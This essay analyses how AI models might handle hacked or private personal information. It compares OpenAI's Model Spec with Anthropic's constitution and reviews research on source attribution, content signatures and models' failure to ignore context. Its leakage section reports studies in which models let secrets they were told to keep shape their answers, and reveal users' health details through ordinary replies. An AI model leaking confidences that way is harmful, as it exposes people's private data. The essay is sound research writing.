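OpenAI tells the assistant to carry out "limited requests to transform or analyze content" when the user supplies the content directly, even if it would otherwise have to withhold the output. Translating, summarising, classifying and reformatting all qualify. In the example, a user uploads a PDF of an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The assistant should produce it, and refusing counts as a violation. If someone without the directory asked for one graduate's personal number, the assistant should decline.

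Under the exception, the assistant may use only the information in the user's text. It may not fill in missing parts, or follow a link or look up a title to get the material. The exception does not extend to actions, and other prohibitions still apply.

OpenAI's main reason is that users who already have the content gain little from a transformed copy, especially when ordinary software can translate or reformat it. The company also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation. The assistant should assume that users have the necessary rights to the files they supply, because the terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. OpenAI itself may block requests, watch for unusual activity or respond to reports of unauthorised content, because the model "will often not have sufficient context" to decide whether a user has those rights.

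OpenAI's Model Spec combined a strict privacy rule with a generous exception even before its last revision of 2025. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier version that already restricted sensitive personal data but allowed transformations of it.

The exception is a provenance rule, but an unusual one, because it depends only on how a fact entered the conversation. How someone acquired the fact before then, which courts have argued about for a century, makes no difference.

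### Dana's file under both rules

The table applies what seems the most natural reading of the two rules to Dana's diagnosis. In each case, the user is a stranger who has not said what they intend to do.

| Where the diagnosis appears | The user just asks for it | The user gives a link | The user pastes the text and wants a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked clinic file | Refuse | Refuse | Summarise |
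| Court record | Refuse | Refuse | Summarise |
| Copy of her private messages | Refuse | Refuse | Summarise |
| Newspaper interview | Probably answer | Probably summarise | Summarise |

The first three rows have the same answer, although one source is stolen, one is a public record and one might be stolen or freely given. The answer depends on whether the user provided the text.

Because the assistant is supposed to presume that users have permission to share what they upload, it can help Dana with her own stolen record and check pages for alterations at a nurse's request. A ban on hacked material would prevent both. But the presumption also lets the hacker upload the files and get a summary, even though a refusal would be most likely to deter someone in that case.

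OpenAI tells the assistant to refuse users who indicate illicit intent, so it should not help Dana's partner after the partner writes that the messages are for blackmail. The right response is less clear if the partner mentions only having copied them from her phone. That admits a past wrong, and sorting the messages may or may not count as facilitating it. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking where the messages came from for the same purpose would go against the spirit of that instruction.

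The rules restrict inferring sensitive information more than summarising stolen information. If a user pastes in Dana's purchase history and asks what illness she has, the answer would be sensitive information that the user didn't supply, so the ban on inferring missing content seems to call for a refusal. An assistant could therefore summarise a stolen diagnosis but not work out the same diagnosis from a purchase history that the user obtained honestly.

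It can also be hard to tell who provided a file. Suppose the partner connects an online drive and asks for help planning a holiday, and the assistant opens the file of copied messages while looking for dates. The partner connected the drive but may not have "directly provided" that file. The label on a message doesn't always show who provided its contents either, because OpenAI's format also uses the "user" role as a catch-all for data the company wants to give the model.

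### Whether the two rules contradict each other

Under these rules, an assistant may not reveal Dana's diagnosis to someone who doesn't have it, but may arrange it in a spreadsheet for someone who already has it. The second rule is an explicit exception to the first, so the rules shouldn't both forbid and allow the same request. The distinction also fits the moral argument fairly well, because Dana's complaint is strongest against disclosure to new people and weakest against translation for someone who has already read the file.

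This division of responsibility is also sensible, up to a point. The user usually has more information than the model about where the file came from. OpenAI can look for patterns across many conversations and act on complaints. The model has only one conversation, perhaps with an unlabelled page in it, which is a poor basis for deciding anyone's rights.

That reasoning fails when the page has a label. The assistant was to presume that the user had rights because it lacked context, but a heading that reads "stolen patient records" gives it some. It would be better to keep the presumption but drop it when there is plain evidence against it. The assistant would still help with unlabelled pages, but it would have to consider what the user wants when a page is labelled as stolen. It needn't refuse, since reporters and the clinic's own security staff have good reasons to work with such files.

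Whether transformation adds little risk also depends on the request. It adds little when the user wants one page translated, and usually little when the user wants the alumni directory converted from a PDF to a spreadsheet, although a telemarketer would find the spreadsheet more useful. It adds more when a user has 10,000 pages of patient records and wants a list of everyone who works at the local school. That request is classification, which the rule expressly permits. The word "limited" might exclude it, but OpenAI doesn't say what the limit is.

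The ban on links protects Dana less than it seems to. A user who has the address of the clinic's file can open it, copy the text, paste it in and get the summary the assistant had refused to give, all in under a minute. The ban does more to restrain agents, which could otherwise open hundreds of such pages without anyone reading them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI added to the 2026 version that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This should rule out having one agent download the file and pass it to another as though a user had supplied it.

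### Remembered facts in the 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 revision of the Spec, which added a section on how the model should use past conversations, memories, files and the results of tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the section requires "contextual integrity", the name of Nissenbaum's theory. In the example, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

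This comes closer to Nissenbaum's idea of a transmission principle than the older rules do. The woman told the model about her pregnancy willingly, but in private, and that condition still applies when the model writes for a different audience. If she had announced the pregnancy in the email thread she was answering, the draft could presumably mention it.

Several other instructions that Cornelißen describes also depend on where a fact came from. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, much as Abrams separated provided data from inferred data. It should not use context "merely because it is available". If a user asks how it used their information, it should answer fully and accurately. It should not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has.

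In the pregnancy example, the model protects its own user. Dana is in a different position when her partner, the user, connects a drive that contains her messages. Contextual integrity should cover her too, since she wrote to her friend in confidence, but the example gives little guidance on handling a user who wants to expose someone else. Cornelißen advises teams to set their own rules for what goes into memory and to keep other people's personal data out of it.

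Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this problem, because hardly anyone would defend announcing the news in a work email. A harder case would be a request for a note explaining why she will miss three mornings next month. "Medical appointments" is true and useful, but it may let her colleagues guess that she is pregnant. The chatbot that mentioned hospital follow-ups on the cancer survivor's insurance form made roughly this mistake.

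The revision also changed how OpenAI explains its root rules. Mowshowitz reports that the explanation now emphasizes preventing the model from "exposing private personal information" more, and physical harm less, which he considers a bad change. For Dana, the emphasis on exposure fits the older privacy rule, which was also about what the assistant reveals and hardly about how somebody got the information.

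### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw, so Anthropic generally prefers to train good values and explain the rules it does impose. The constitution's lists of harms and values include privacy as one of several values for Claude to weigh, but they contain no rule on hacked material.

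Under Anthropic's approach, Claude should consider whether information is freely available, since its help makes less difference when people can easily get the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's privacy rule gives availability no weight for private details. So once the hacker posts the clinic's files online, Anthropic's approach, unlike OpenAI's, treats the posting as a weak reason for Claude to help with them, which is the laundering problem again. How much this reason counts depends a lot on what is considered freely available. Although anyone can download a file from an obscure forum, few people who search for Dana's name will find it there, so an assistant that summarised it for them would cause most of her exposure.

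Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude usually can't verify what people claim about themselves. They suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that is best for the whole group. If the message is one page from the clinic's files and a request to translate it, Claude should probably help, because the senders might include patients, relatives, lawyers and reporters, and an occasional blackmailer could get a translation anywhere.

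Suppose the message contains the whole file and a request for the name, address and diagnosis of every teacher in it. Few honest people would need that list, and a single blackmailer could do great harm with it. Claude should probably refuse, or at least find out what the list is for. This seems better than the result under OpenAI's exception, which permits classification whether the material is one page or ten thousand.

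Where information came from can be evidence about who is asking. People who paste in an unlabelled blood test are mostly patients trying to understand their own results. People who paste in a page headed "stolen patient records" include more reporters, security staff and criminals. Claude could respond differently to the two pages because the likely users differ, without believing that theft itself makes information wrong to use.

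The constitution separates principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should consider. Dana is a principal when she pastes in her own record and can explain what she wants, but if an insurer pastes in the same page, she is a third party and Claude has to work out her interests without hearing from her.

Askell and colleagues give two reasons to be wary of a blanket refusal. They say an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, so turning away the nurse who is checking for altered records has a real downside. They also think training a model on a narrow rule can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, may come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model that learned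 to refuse every hacked file might likewise put avoiding blame ahead of protecting Dana. This worry is plausible, but it is a prediction about training, and a well-explained rule might not have that effect.

Because Claude relies on judgment, Dana can't tell from the constitution what it would say to her employer. Askell and colleagues recognise this drawback, and they say firm rules make more sense when mistakes could do severe harm, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment may encourage people to manipulate the model. Stolen personal files clearly meet the last condition, since any user can claim to be the clinic's security contractor. Some also meet the first, such as a file with the address of a patient who is hiding from a violent former partner. By Anthropic's criteria, there is a decent case for a short, firm rule against giving out details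 like that. The rule wouldn't need to mention hacking, because the address would be just as dangerous if Claude had found it in a property register.

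## Whether a model can tell where its information came from

A rule about hacked material works only if the assistant can recognise such material. How well it can do so depends on how it got the information. If the model learned Dana's diagnosis in training, it has almost no clues about whether the diagnosis came from a hack. It has more clues if a search found the diagnosis. If a user uploaded it, some of the clues are useful and others are worthless.

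### Why training loses the source

In the main stage of training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. If the clinic's stolen file is in the training data, the line with Dana's diagnosis slightly changes a great many parameters, and later passages change the same parameters again. The finished model contains no record of which passage changed which parameter.

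The developer may have a list of the web addresses its crawler visited, but standard training teaches the model the text without connecting it to a source. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as often "oblivious" to where their knowledge came from.

Suppose the training data include both the stolen file and Dana's newspaper interview. Both make the model more likely to state the same diagnosis. A database could store the provenance as *h·p* + *q*, so that someone could later remove the first term by setting *h* to 0, but a trained model's parameters hold only the combined effect of the two sources.

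A user can still ask the model where it learned something, but the model may invent the answer. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models working without search invented 86% of their references, and in one case as many as 91.4%. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models probably invent fewer. But even if a model names a real newspaper article about Dana, it may have learned the diagnosis somewhere else.

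### Training a model to name its sources

Khalifa and colleagues tried to fix this by giving every training document an identifier. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and continued training a small model on them. They used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with a citation, then tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model ranked the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. The figure fell to 39.8% when the identifiers were random digits instead of fragments of people's surnames.

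That is far better than guessing among 100,000 documents, but the model is still wrong more than half the time. Repeating the identifiers also made the training text about 80% longer. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document added less text, but it worked poorly unless the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

Huang and colleagues moved from invented biographies to Wikipedia, scientific papers and ordinary web pages. They generated extra training text that restated each fact in different ways, and trained the model both to recall facts from a document's title and to name the title when given a fact. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with simply adding the title to the end of each document. Citation accuracy was still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original collection, but generating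 that much text would be very expensive for a developer with trillions of words.

For questions that needed long answers, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the statement. By that standard, a model that learned Dana's diagnosis from the hacked file could correctly cite her interview. That citation would let a reader check the fact, but applying a provenance rule requires knowing which document the model learned from. Even then, the title of a document on a file-sharing site might not reveal that somebody stole it.

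Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by adding identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. A provenance rule would need nearly the opposite, because documents of doubtful origin need labels most.

### Searching the training data for a match

Another approach searches a model's training data for the words the model produced, without changing the model. The Allen Institute for AI makes this possible for its OLMo models by publishing both the models and their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of one model's training data. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length.

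If an OLMo model repeated a whole sentence from the clinic's file, OLMoTrace could find the file almost at once. It would probably fail if the file listed the diagnosis as a code in a table and the model wrote it as a sentence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness in computer code. On passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method because each new name interrupted the match.

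A match doesn't prove where the information came from either. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents the tool retrieves should not be read as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The tool might find the sentence "Dana was diagnosed in March" in a newspaper that the model barely learned from. They also warn that the tool can expose personal information in the training data, so somebody checking whether a model had learned from the clinic's file might read the file itself. The method also needs the complete training data, which most large developers keep private.

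### Estimating which documents mattered

Data attribution tries to measure causes directly. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, the aim is to estimate how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or gave it a different weight. For the clinic's file, this means

effect of the file = output after training with it − output after training without it.

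The obvious way to find out how a document affected a model is to train the model twice, once with the document and once without it, but doing this for every document would take far too much computation. Influence functions, the best-known shortcut, start from the trained model and use calculus to estimate how it would have changed if one document had been given slightly more or less weight in training.

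Influence estimates are hard to check because checking them requires the retraining they are meant to avoid. Retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time, or nearly eight months on a single processor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

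Facts seem particularly hard to trace to specific training examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on small models and found it hard to isolate the examples responsible for a fact. Its largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, less than an eight-hundredth of what OLMoTrace searches, so larger models may behave differently. The results can also change with the randomness of training. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer accused of training a model on stolen files would have a reason to do that.

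Even a perfect attribution estimate would measure only how much the model's answer depended on each document. A provenance rule depends on where the information in those documents originally came from. Suppose a model gives Dana's diagnosis a probability of 90%, and would have given it 89% without the clinic's file because forty newspapers had repeated the story. The file's effect is only one percentage point, even though all forty newspapers got the diagnosis from the hack.

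### An argument about where Claude got an idea

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's DNA contains repeats that resemble those of CRISPR, the system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the discovery had taken "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA data for 21 hours.

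Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it for research, according to a New York Times story republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

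Mestre later told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". But Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests.

Outsiders can't settle this because they can't search Claude's training data or compare Anthropic's report with Mestre's unpublished drafts. Even access to both might not be enough. If the drafts were in the training data, the agents could still have found the repeats independently, since the pattern was in the DNA they searched. Another bioengineer told the Times that many people in the field knew about these systems, so the idea could have come from elsewhere even if the drafts weren't in the data. Only retraining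 Claude without the drafts and repeating the search would come close to an answer.

Mestre is an expert who knew what he had shared, when, and with which company. Dana would be in a much weaker position if a model repeated her diagnosis, because she has never seen the hacker's file and may not know which websites copied it.

### Whether the model can tell a document from its own memory

It is easier for a model to distinguish what it read in the conversation from what it learned in training. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. When the document said that the capital of France was Tokyo, the models generally answered "Tokyo" and correctly named the document as the source.

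To find out how, they altered the models' stored internal state after the answer but before the question about its source. Removing the document never changed what the models reported, but copying in the state from another run, in which the same question and answer had followed a different document, always did. This suggests that the models identify the answer's source from a trace left over from producing the answer, rather than by rereading the document.

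That is better than a guess, but Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such reports are reliable in general. Models seem to have more difficulty in longer conversations. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models attributed sources almost perfectly in single trials. However, their pattern of errors changed after a delay, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy once they were corrected.

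Measuring the model from outside has also had mixed results. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tested an internal signal meant to detect when a model relies on memory instead of retrieved text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the signal scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of book passages, but 0.48 to 0.55 on another dataset.

An assistant can therefore often tell a user that Dana's diagnosis came from the file they pasted in, but it still has to work out where the file came from.

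### What a web address can reveal

A web address, like the other details in a search result, usually shows who published the information but not how they got it. Sometimes knowing the publisher is enough to infer how. If Dana's clinic file is on a site where a ransomware gang posts its victims' data, somebody almost certainly stole it.

Most web addresses reveal less about where information came from. A link to a cloud storage folder may be a string of random characters. A forum may host both stolen spreadsheets and recipes, so its address doesn't distinguish between them. When people copy material from site to site, the address identifies only the latest publisher.

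A list of known leak sites helps with the obvious cases, but it needs constant updating because thieves can open a new site in minutes. It can also block the wrong pages, such as a security company's page that might have the name of the breach in its web address but contain only advice for the clinic's patients.

### Clues in an uploaded file

An uploaded file may not even have an address, so the assistant has to judge its origin from its format, name, contents and whatever the user says about it. Each can be missing or forged, or have an innocent explanation, as the table shows for the clinic's files.

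| Clue | Why it may be missing | Innocent explanation | How someone could forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks like a database dump, with internal ID numbers and thousands of rows | The user pastes a single row | The clinic's own staff export data in this format | Arrange invented patients in the same columns |
| The file is called "clinic_leak_full" | Renaming it takes a few seconds | A security firm named its copy after the incident | Give the name to an ordinary file |
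| It contains a ransom note or the word "confidential" | Someone deleted the line | Many office emails end with a confidentiality notice | Type the words in |
| It matches a breach that was in the news | The breach was small or very recent | A patient has her own record from that clinic | Copy the clinic's letterhead |
| The user says where it came from | Most people don't explain | "I stole this from my sister" may refer to a recipe | Claim to be the clinic's security contractor |

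Some people would benefit from forging signs of theft. If assistants refused anything labelled as stolen, a clinic that overcharged its patients could make its price list harder for them to analyse by labelling it as stolen.

Several clues together are much better evidence than one. If a user uploads a table of 40,000 patients with a ransom note at the top and asks which of them are rich, the data was almost certainly stolen. But no clue in the file can settle every case, because two copies with different histories can be identical. Dana might download her record from the clinic's website, and the hacker might copy the same page from the clinic's server without permission.

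### What a digital signature proves

Signed metadata can make some claims about a file much harder to forge. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a record to the file. The record can include which device or software made the file, when it was made, how it was later edited, whether AI generated any of it, and which earlier files went into it. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the content and a signature from whoever vouches for the record. If someone changes the content afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.

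Suppose the clinic signed its records this way. If a hacker added a false diagnosis to Dana's page, the page would no longer match its signature, so the standard would help detect changes made after a theft. An exact copy would still pass the check, and this proof that the stolen page was genuine might make it more useful to a blackmailer.

The record doesn't show whether Dana consented to sharing the file, because the clinic's software signs the file before anyone steals it. Copying the file adds nothing to the record, and a thief has no reason to add an entry about the theft. Consent also depends on who receives the file, but the signature is the same whether the file reaches Dana's doctor or her employer. A related specification lets the signer state whether developers may train AI on the file, but this only records what the clinic permits, which may differ from what Dana wants.

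The record is also easy to lose. Some websites remove metadata when people upload files, and a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything, but a model may treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found that an incomplete reference list can make AI models miss errors they would otherwise catch. They asked models to spot answers that cited a replaced internet standard, and deliberately left some replacements out of the list. In the 24 cases with a missing entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 errors when it had only the documents, but just 1 when it also had the list. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9. Warning the models that the list was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four, but also brought back false alarms. An assistant with a list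 of known breaches might likewise clear a stolen file because it wasn't on the list, even if the file contained a ransom note.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a developer builds a good detector of stolen files anyway. The numbers here are invented to illustrate a general problem. Users upload 10,000 files, of which 1% are stolen. The detector catches 90% of the stolen files and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

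- Of the 100 stolen files, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 innocent files, it flags 495.
- Of the 585 files it flags, 90 are stolen, which is about 15%.

So if the assistant refused every flagged file, it would turn away more than five innocent users for every stolen file it stopped. The reason is that innocent files are so common that even a small error rate produces a lot of errors. If *b* is the share of uploads that are stolen, the share of flags that are right is

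0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

The next table keeps the detector the same and changes only *b*.

| Stolen files among the 10,000 | Stolen files flagged | Innocent files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

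Probably nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and it must vary a lot between kinds of file. It is probably tiny for blood tests and holiday photos, and much higher for spreadsheets that list thousands of strangers with their passwords. A developer could run the detector only on files like those spreadsheets, where a flag would more likely be correct.

Catching more stolen files would hardly help in the original example. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the error rate on innocent files from 5% to 0.5% would raise the figure to about 65%. Some of the users with stolen files would be reporters, the clinic's security staff or Dana herself, so even a correct flag doesn't show that the assistant should refuse.

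### What users learn from a refusal

A detector's success rate can also fall once people know what it looks for. Suppose a nurse uploads a page and says it came from the clinic breach, and the assistant refuses to check it for alterations. When she uploads it again the next day without saying where it came from, the assistant helps, so she and anyone she tells will learn to leave out the source.

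If enough users with stolen files did the same, the detector might catch 30% of them instead of 90%. In the original example, it would then flag 30 stolen files and still flag 495 innocent ones, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct. It would mostly catch people who were honest or hadn't heard about the rule, while a blackmailer would have deleted the label before the first upload.

The assistant would also lose useful information. If it knew that a page came from a breach, it could tell the nurse that somebody might have altered the page, or leave patients' names out of a summary. OpenAI presumes that users have the right to share what they upload, which avoids most of this problem because honest users have little reason to hide where a file came from. They would also have much less reason to hide it if the assistant gave a warning instead of refusing.

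## Whether a model can set aside what it has already read

An assistant may learn that a page is stolen only after the text is in its context window. Suppose a user pastes in a page from the clinic's hacked file and then asks whether Dana would suit a night shift. A provenance rule could require the assistant to answer as if it had never seen the page. That is harder than not mentioning the diagnosis. Anyone can see whether an answer mentions the diagnosis, but checking whether the diagnosis influenced the answer requires comparing it with the same assistant's answer without the page.

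Judges have long given juries instructions of this kind, and psychologists have measured how well people follow them.

### Jurors told to disregard evidence

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. In a typical study, people read about a trial and give a verdict. Some also learn of evidence that the judge tells them to disregard, and the researchers compare their verdicts with those of people who never learned of it. The judge's instruction didn't fully remove the effect of the inadmissible evidence, and verdicts still showed a small but consistent shift in the direction the evidence pointed.

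The judge's reason for the instruction made a difference. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a finding from the same review that, for evidence favouring the prosecution, the instruction worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. A 1997 study quoted in *Effective?* (2019), a post on a class blog about juries, similarly found that jurors disregarded evidence that lacked credibility, but not evidence that the judge excluded on a legal technicality.

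This is a problem for provenance rules. People seem fairly willing to ignore evidence they think is unreliable, but a provenance rule requires them to ignore evidence that may well be true, such as Dana's clinic notes.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) tested four ways to help mock jurors disregard evidence: making them suspicious, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, getting them to commit to doing so, and asking them to advise future jurors. The measures worked best together. In a hypothetical murder trial, jurors who received all four convicted less often than the comparison groups, including one that had never heard the evidence. The combined measures may therefore have made some jurors lean towards the defendant instead of simply putting the evidence aside.

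### Judges who excluded evidence and used it anyway

Judges might do better, since they have training and know why the rules exist. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested this at five training conferences for American judges. Each judge decided cases based on short written descriptions. For each case, some judges got a version with information they were supposed to ignore, and the others got one without it. Where judges had to rule on whether to admit the information, the table counts only those who excluded it.

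| What the judges had to ignore | Decisions of judges who hadn't seen it | Decisions of judges who had |
|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's confidential talk with a lawyer | 55.6% found for the plaintiff | 29.2% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
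| A plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant gave prosecutors, who had promised not to use them against him | 78 months in prison | 85.9 months |
| What a police search had found | 23.9% thought the search justified | 27.7% |
| A confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

The old fraud conviction had only a marginally significant effect, but the settlement demands, the confidential talk, the sexual history and the broken promise all had clear effects. In the last two rows, the judges apparently did set the information aside. The confession was accurate and damning, because the suspect described where the robber had dropped the mask and gun, which the police hadn't told him. Yet judges who had read it convicted almost as rarely as those who hadn't. These experiments could have missed a modest effect,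 since the one about the search had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference.

The type of rule doesn't explain which rules the judges managed to follow. The rules about the confession, the lawyer and the prosecutors' promise are all provenance rules, because the judges could have used the same facts if they had come from somewhere else. Of these three, the judges managed to follow only the rule about the confession. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the prospect of an appeal may have made judges more careful about the search and the confession. Judges may also have rules of thumb for searches, such as rejecting any search based only on an officer's claim to have smelled drugs, which would leave little room for anything else they know to affect the decision.

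One judge in the experiment about the lawyer drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues similarly recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence and another decide the case, so that the second judge never learns what the first one excluded.

### Models shown something they should ignore

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, and an earlier grade may still be in the context window when a model grades a revised version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the task, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4.

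Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when shown the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The marks from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, hardly changed. The models weren't told that the earlier score was random, so giving it some weight was somewhat reasonable. But a warning to disregard the information, which the researchers tried on one task, did not reduce the effect. In a separate test on a company's data, a wrong earlier label turned about 10% of correct judgments into errors, but the warning did improve accuracy.

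In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, first with nothing else in the context window and then with one or two failed solutions. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 52% to 18% after reading a single failed attempt. Leading models were affected much less. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems.

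Cheng and colleagues then told some of the models that the attempt was wrong, but accuracy still fell on most of the tests. In a number puzzle where the structure of two solutions can be compared exactly, the models' new solutions stayed closer to the failed attempt than solutions they had produced from scratch did. Mock jurors, by contrast, did fairly well at disregarding evidence they had reason to disbelieve.

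An assistant can also follow an instruction to keep something secret and still let it affect what it writes. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave models a secret word and told them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. No story contained the word, but a model given "violin" wrote about an elegant stringed instrument. A second model, asked to match a word to one of two stories, was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

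A stricter instruction led most models to steer their writing away from the secret. One model, told to avoid every theme connected with "patience", wrote about a furious man smashing a plate and speeding down a highway. Some jurors may overcorrect similarly. If an assistant reads that Dana is ill and tries hard to ignore this, it might praise her energy a little too much in a reference.

Short jokes revealed nothing, largely because several models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. This resembles the judges' rules of thumb. When a task has only one natural answer, forbidden information is unlikely to change it. An assistant can therefore probably convert a date or translate a sentence without being influenced by Dana's diagnosis, but a request for advice about her is much riskier.

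In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, which all of them refused to state when asked. The researchers could still reconstruct two-digit secrets from several models' ordinary answers almost perfectly, and four-digit secrets from one model 82% of the time. Two models largely resisted. Reconstructing the secrets takes deliberate preparation, so an ordinary reader wouldn't notice anything. But the researchers also did better than chance at using routine answers to infer health conditions and financial events in users' stored memories, which is closer to Dana's situation. One model leaked much more when given a long, detailed confidentiality instruction than when given a brief one.

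More capable models recover better from a failed attempt at a maths problem, but in Holtzman and West's experiments the smallest models revealed nothing while larger ones in the same families revealed a lot. A larger model is probably better at using everything it has read, including the parts it is supposed to ignore.

### Why an instruction doesn't delete the text

Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, propose a cause. When a model produces the next word, it gives each earlier piece of text a score for relevance and turns the scores into weights. In simplified form,

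weight of one piece = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the pieces).

Suppose the context window contains three pieces of text: the user's question, Dana's page and an instruction to ignore the page. If all three score 0, each gets a third of the weight. If the instruction works well and lowers the page's score to −5, the page's weight falls to 0.007 / 2.007, or roughly 0.3%, since e^(−5) is about 0.007. The instruction reduces the page's influence, but the page remains in the context window, and no finite score makes its weight exactly zero.

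The argument is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. A real model repeats this calculation many times in many layers, and a weight of 0.3% may change nothing in the final answer, as with the short jokes. The evidence Cheng and Song add is also thin, because it comes from one person's experience with one set of prompts. The mathematics still means that a developer can't prove an instruction will make a model ignore Dana's page, and has to measure whether it does.

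The obvious remedy is to remove the file from the model's context. If a user pastes in Dana's file and later asks an unrelated question about her, the program running the model could submit the question again in a new context window without the file, much as a court might hand a case to another judge. Generating one more answer takes little extra compute, but the program has to identify and remove the right text, along with any summary or memory the assistant made from it.

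### Tests of rules about origin

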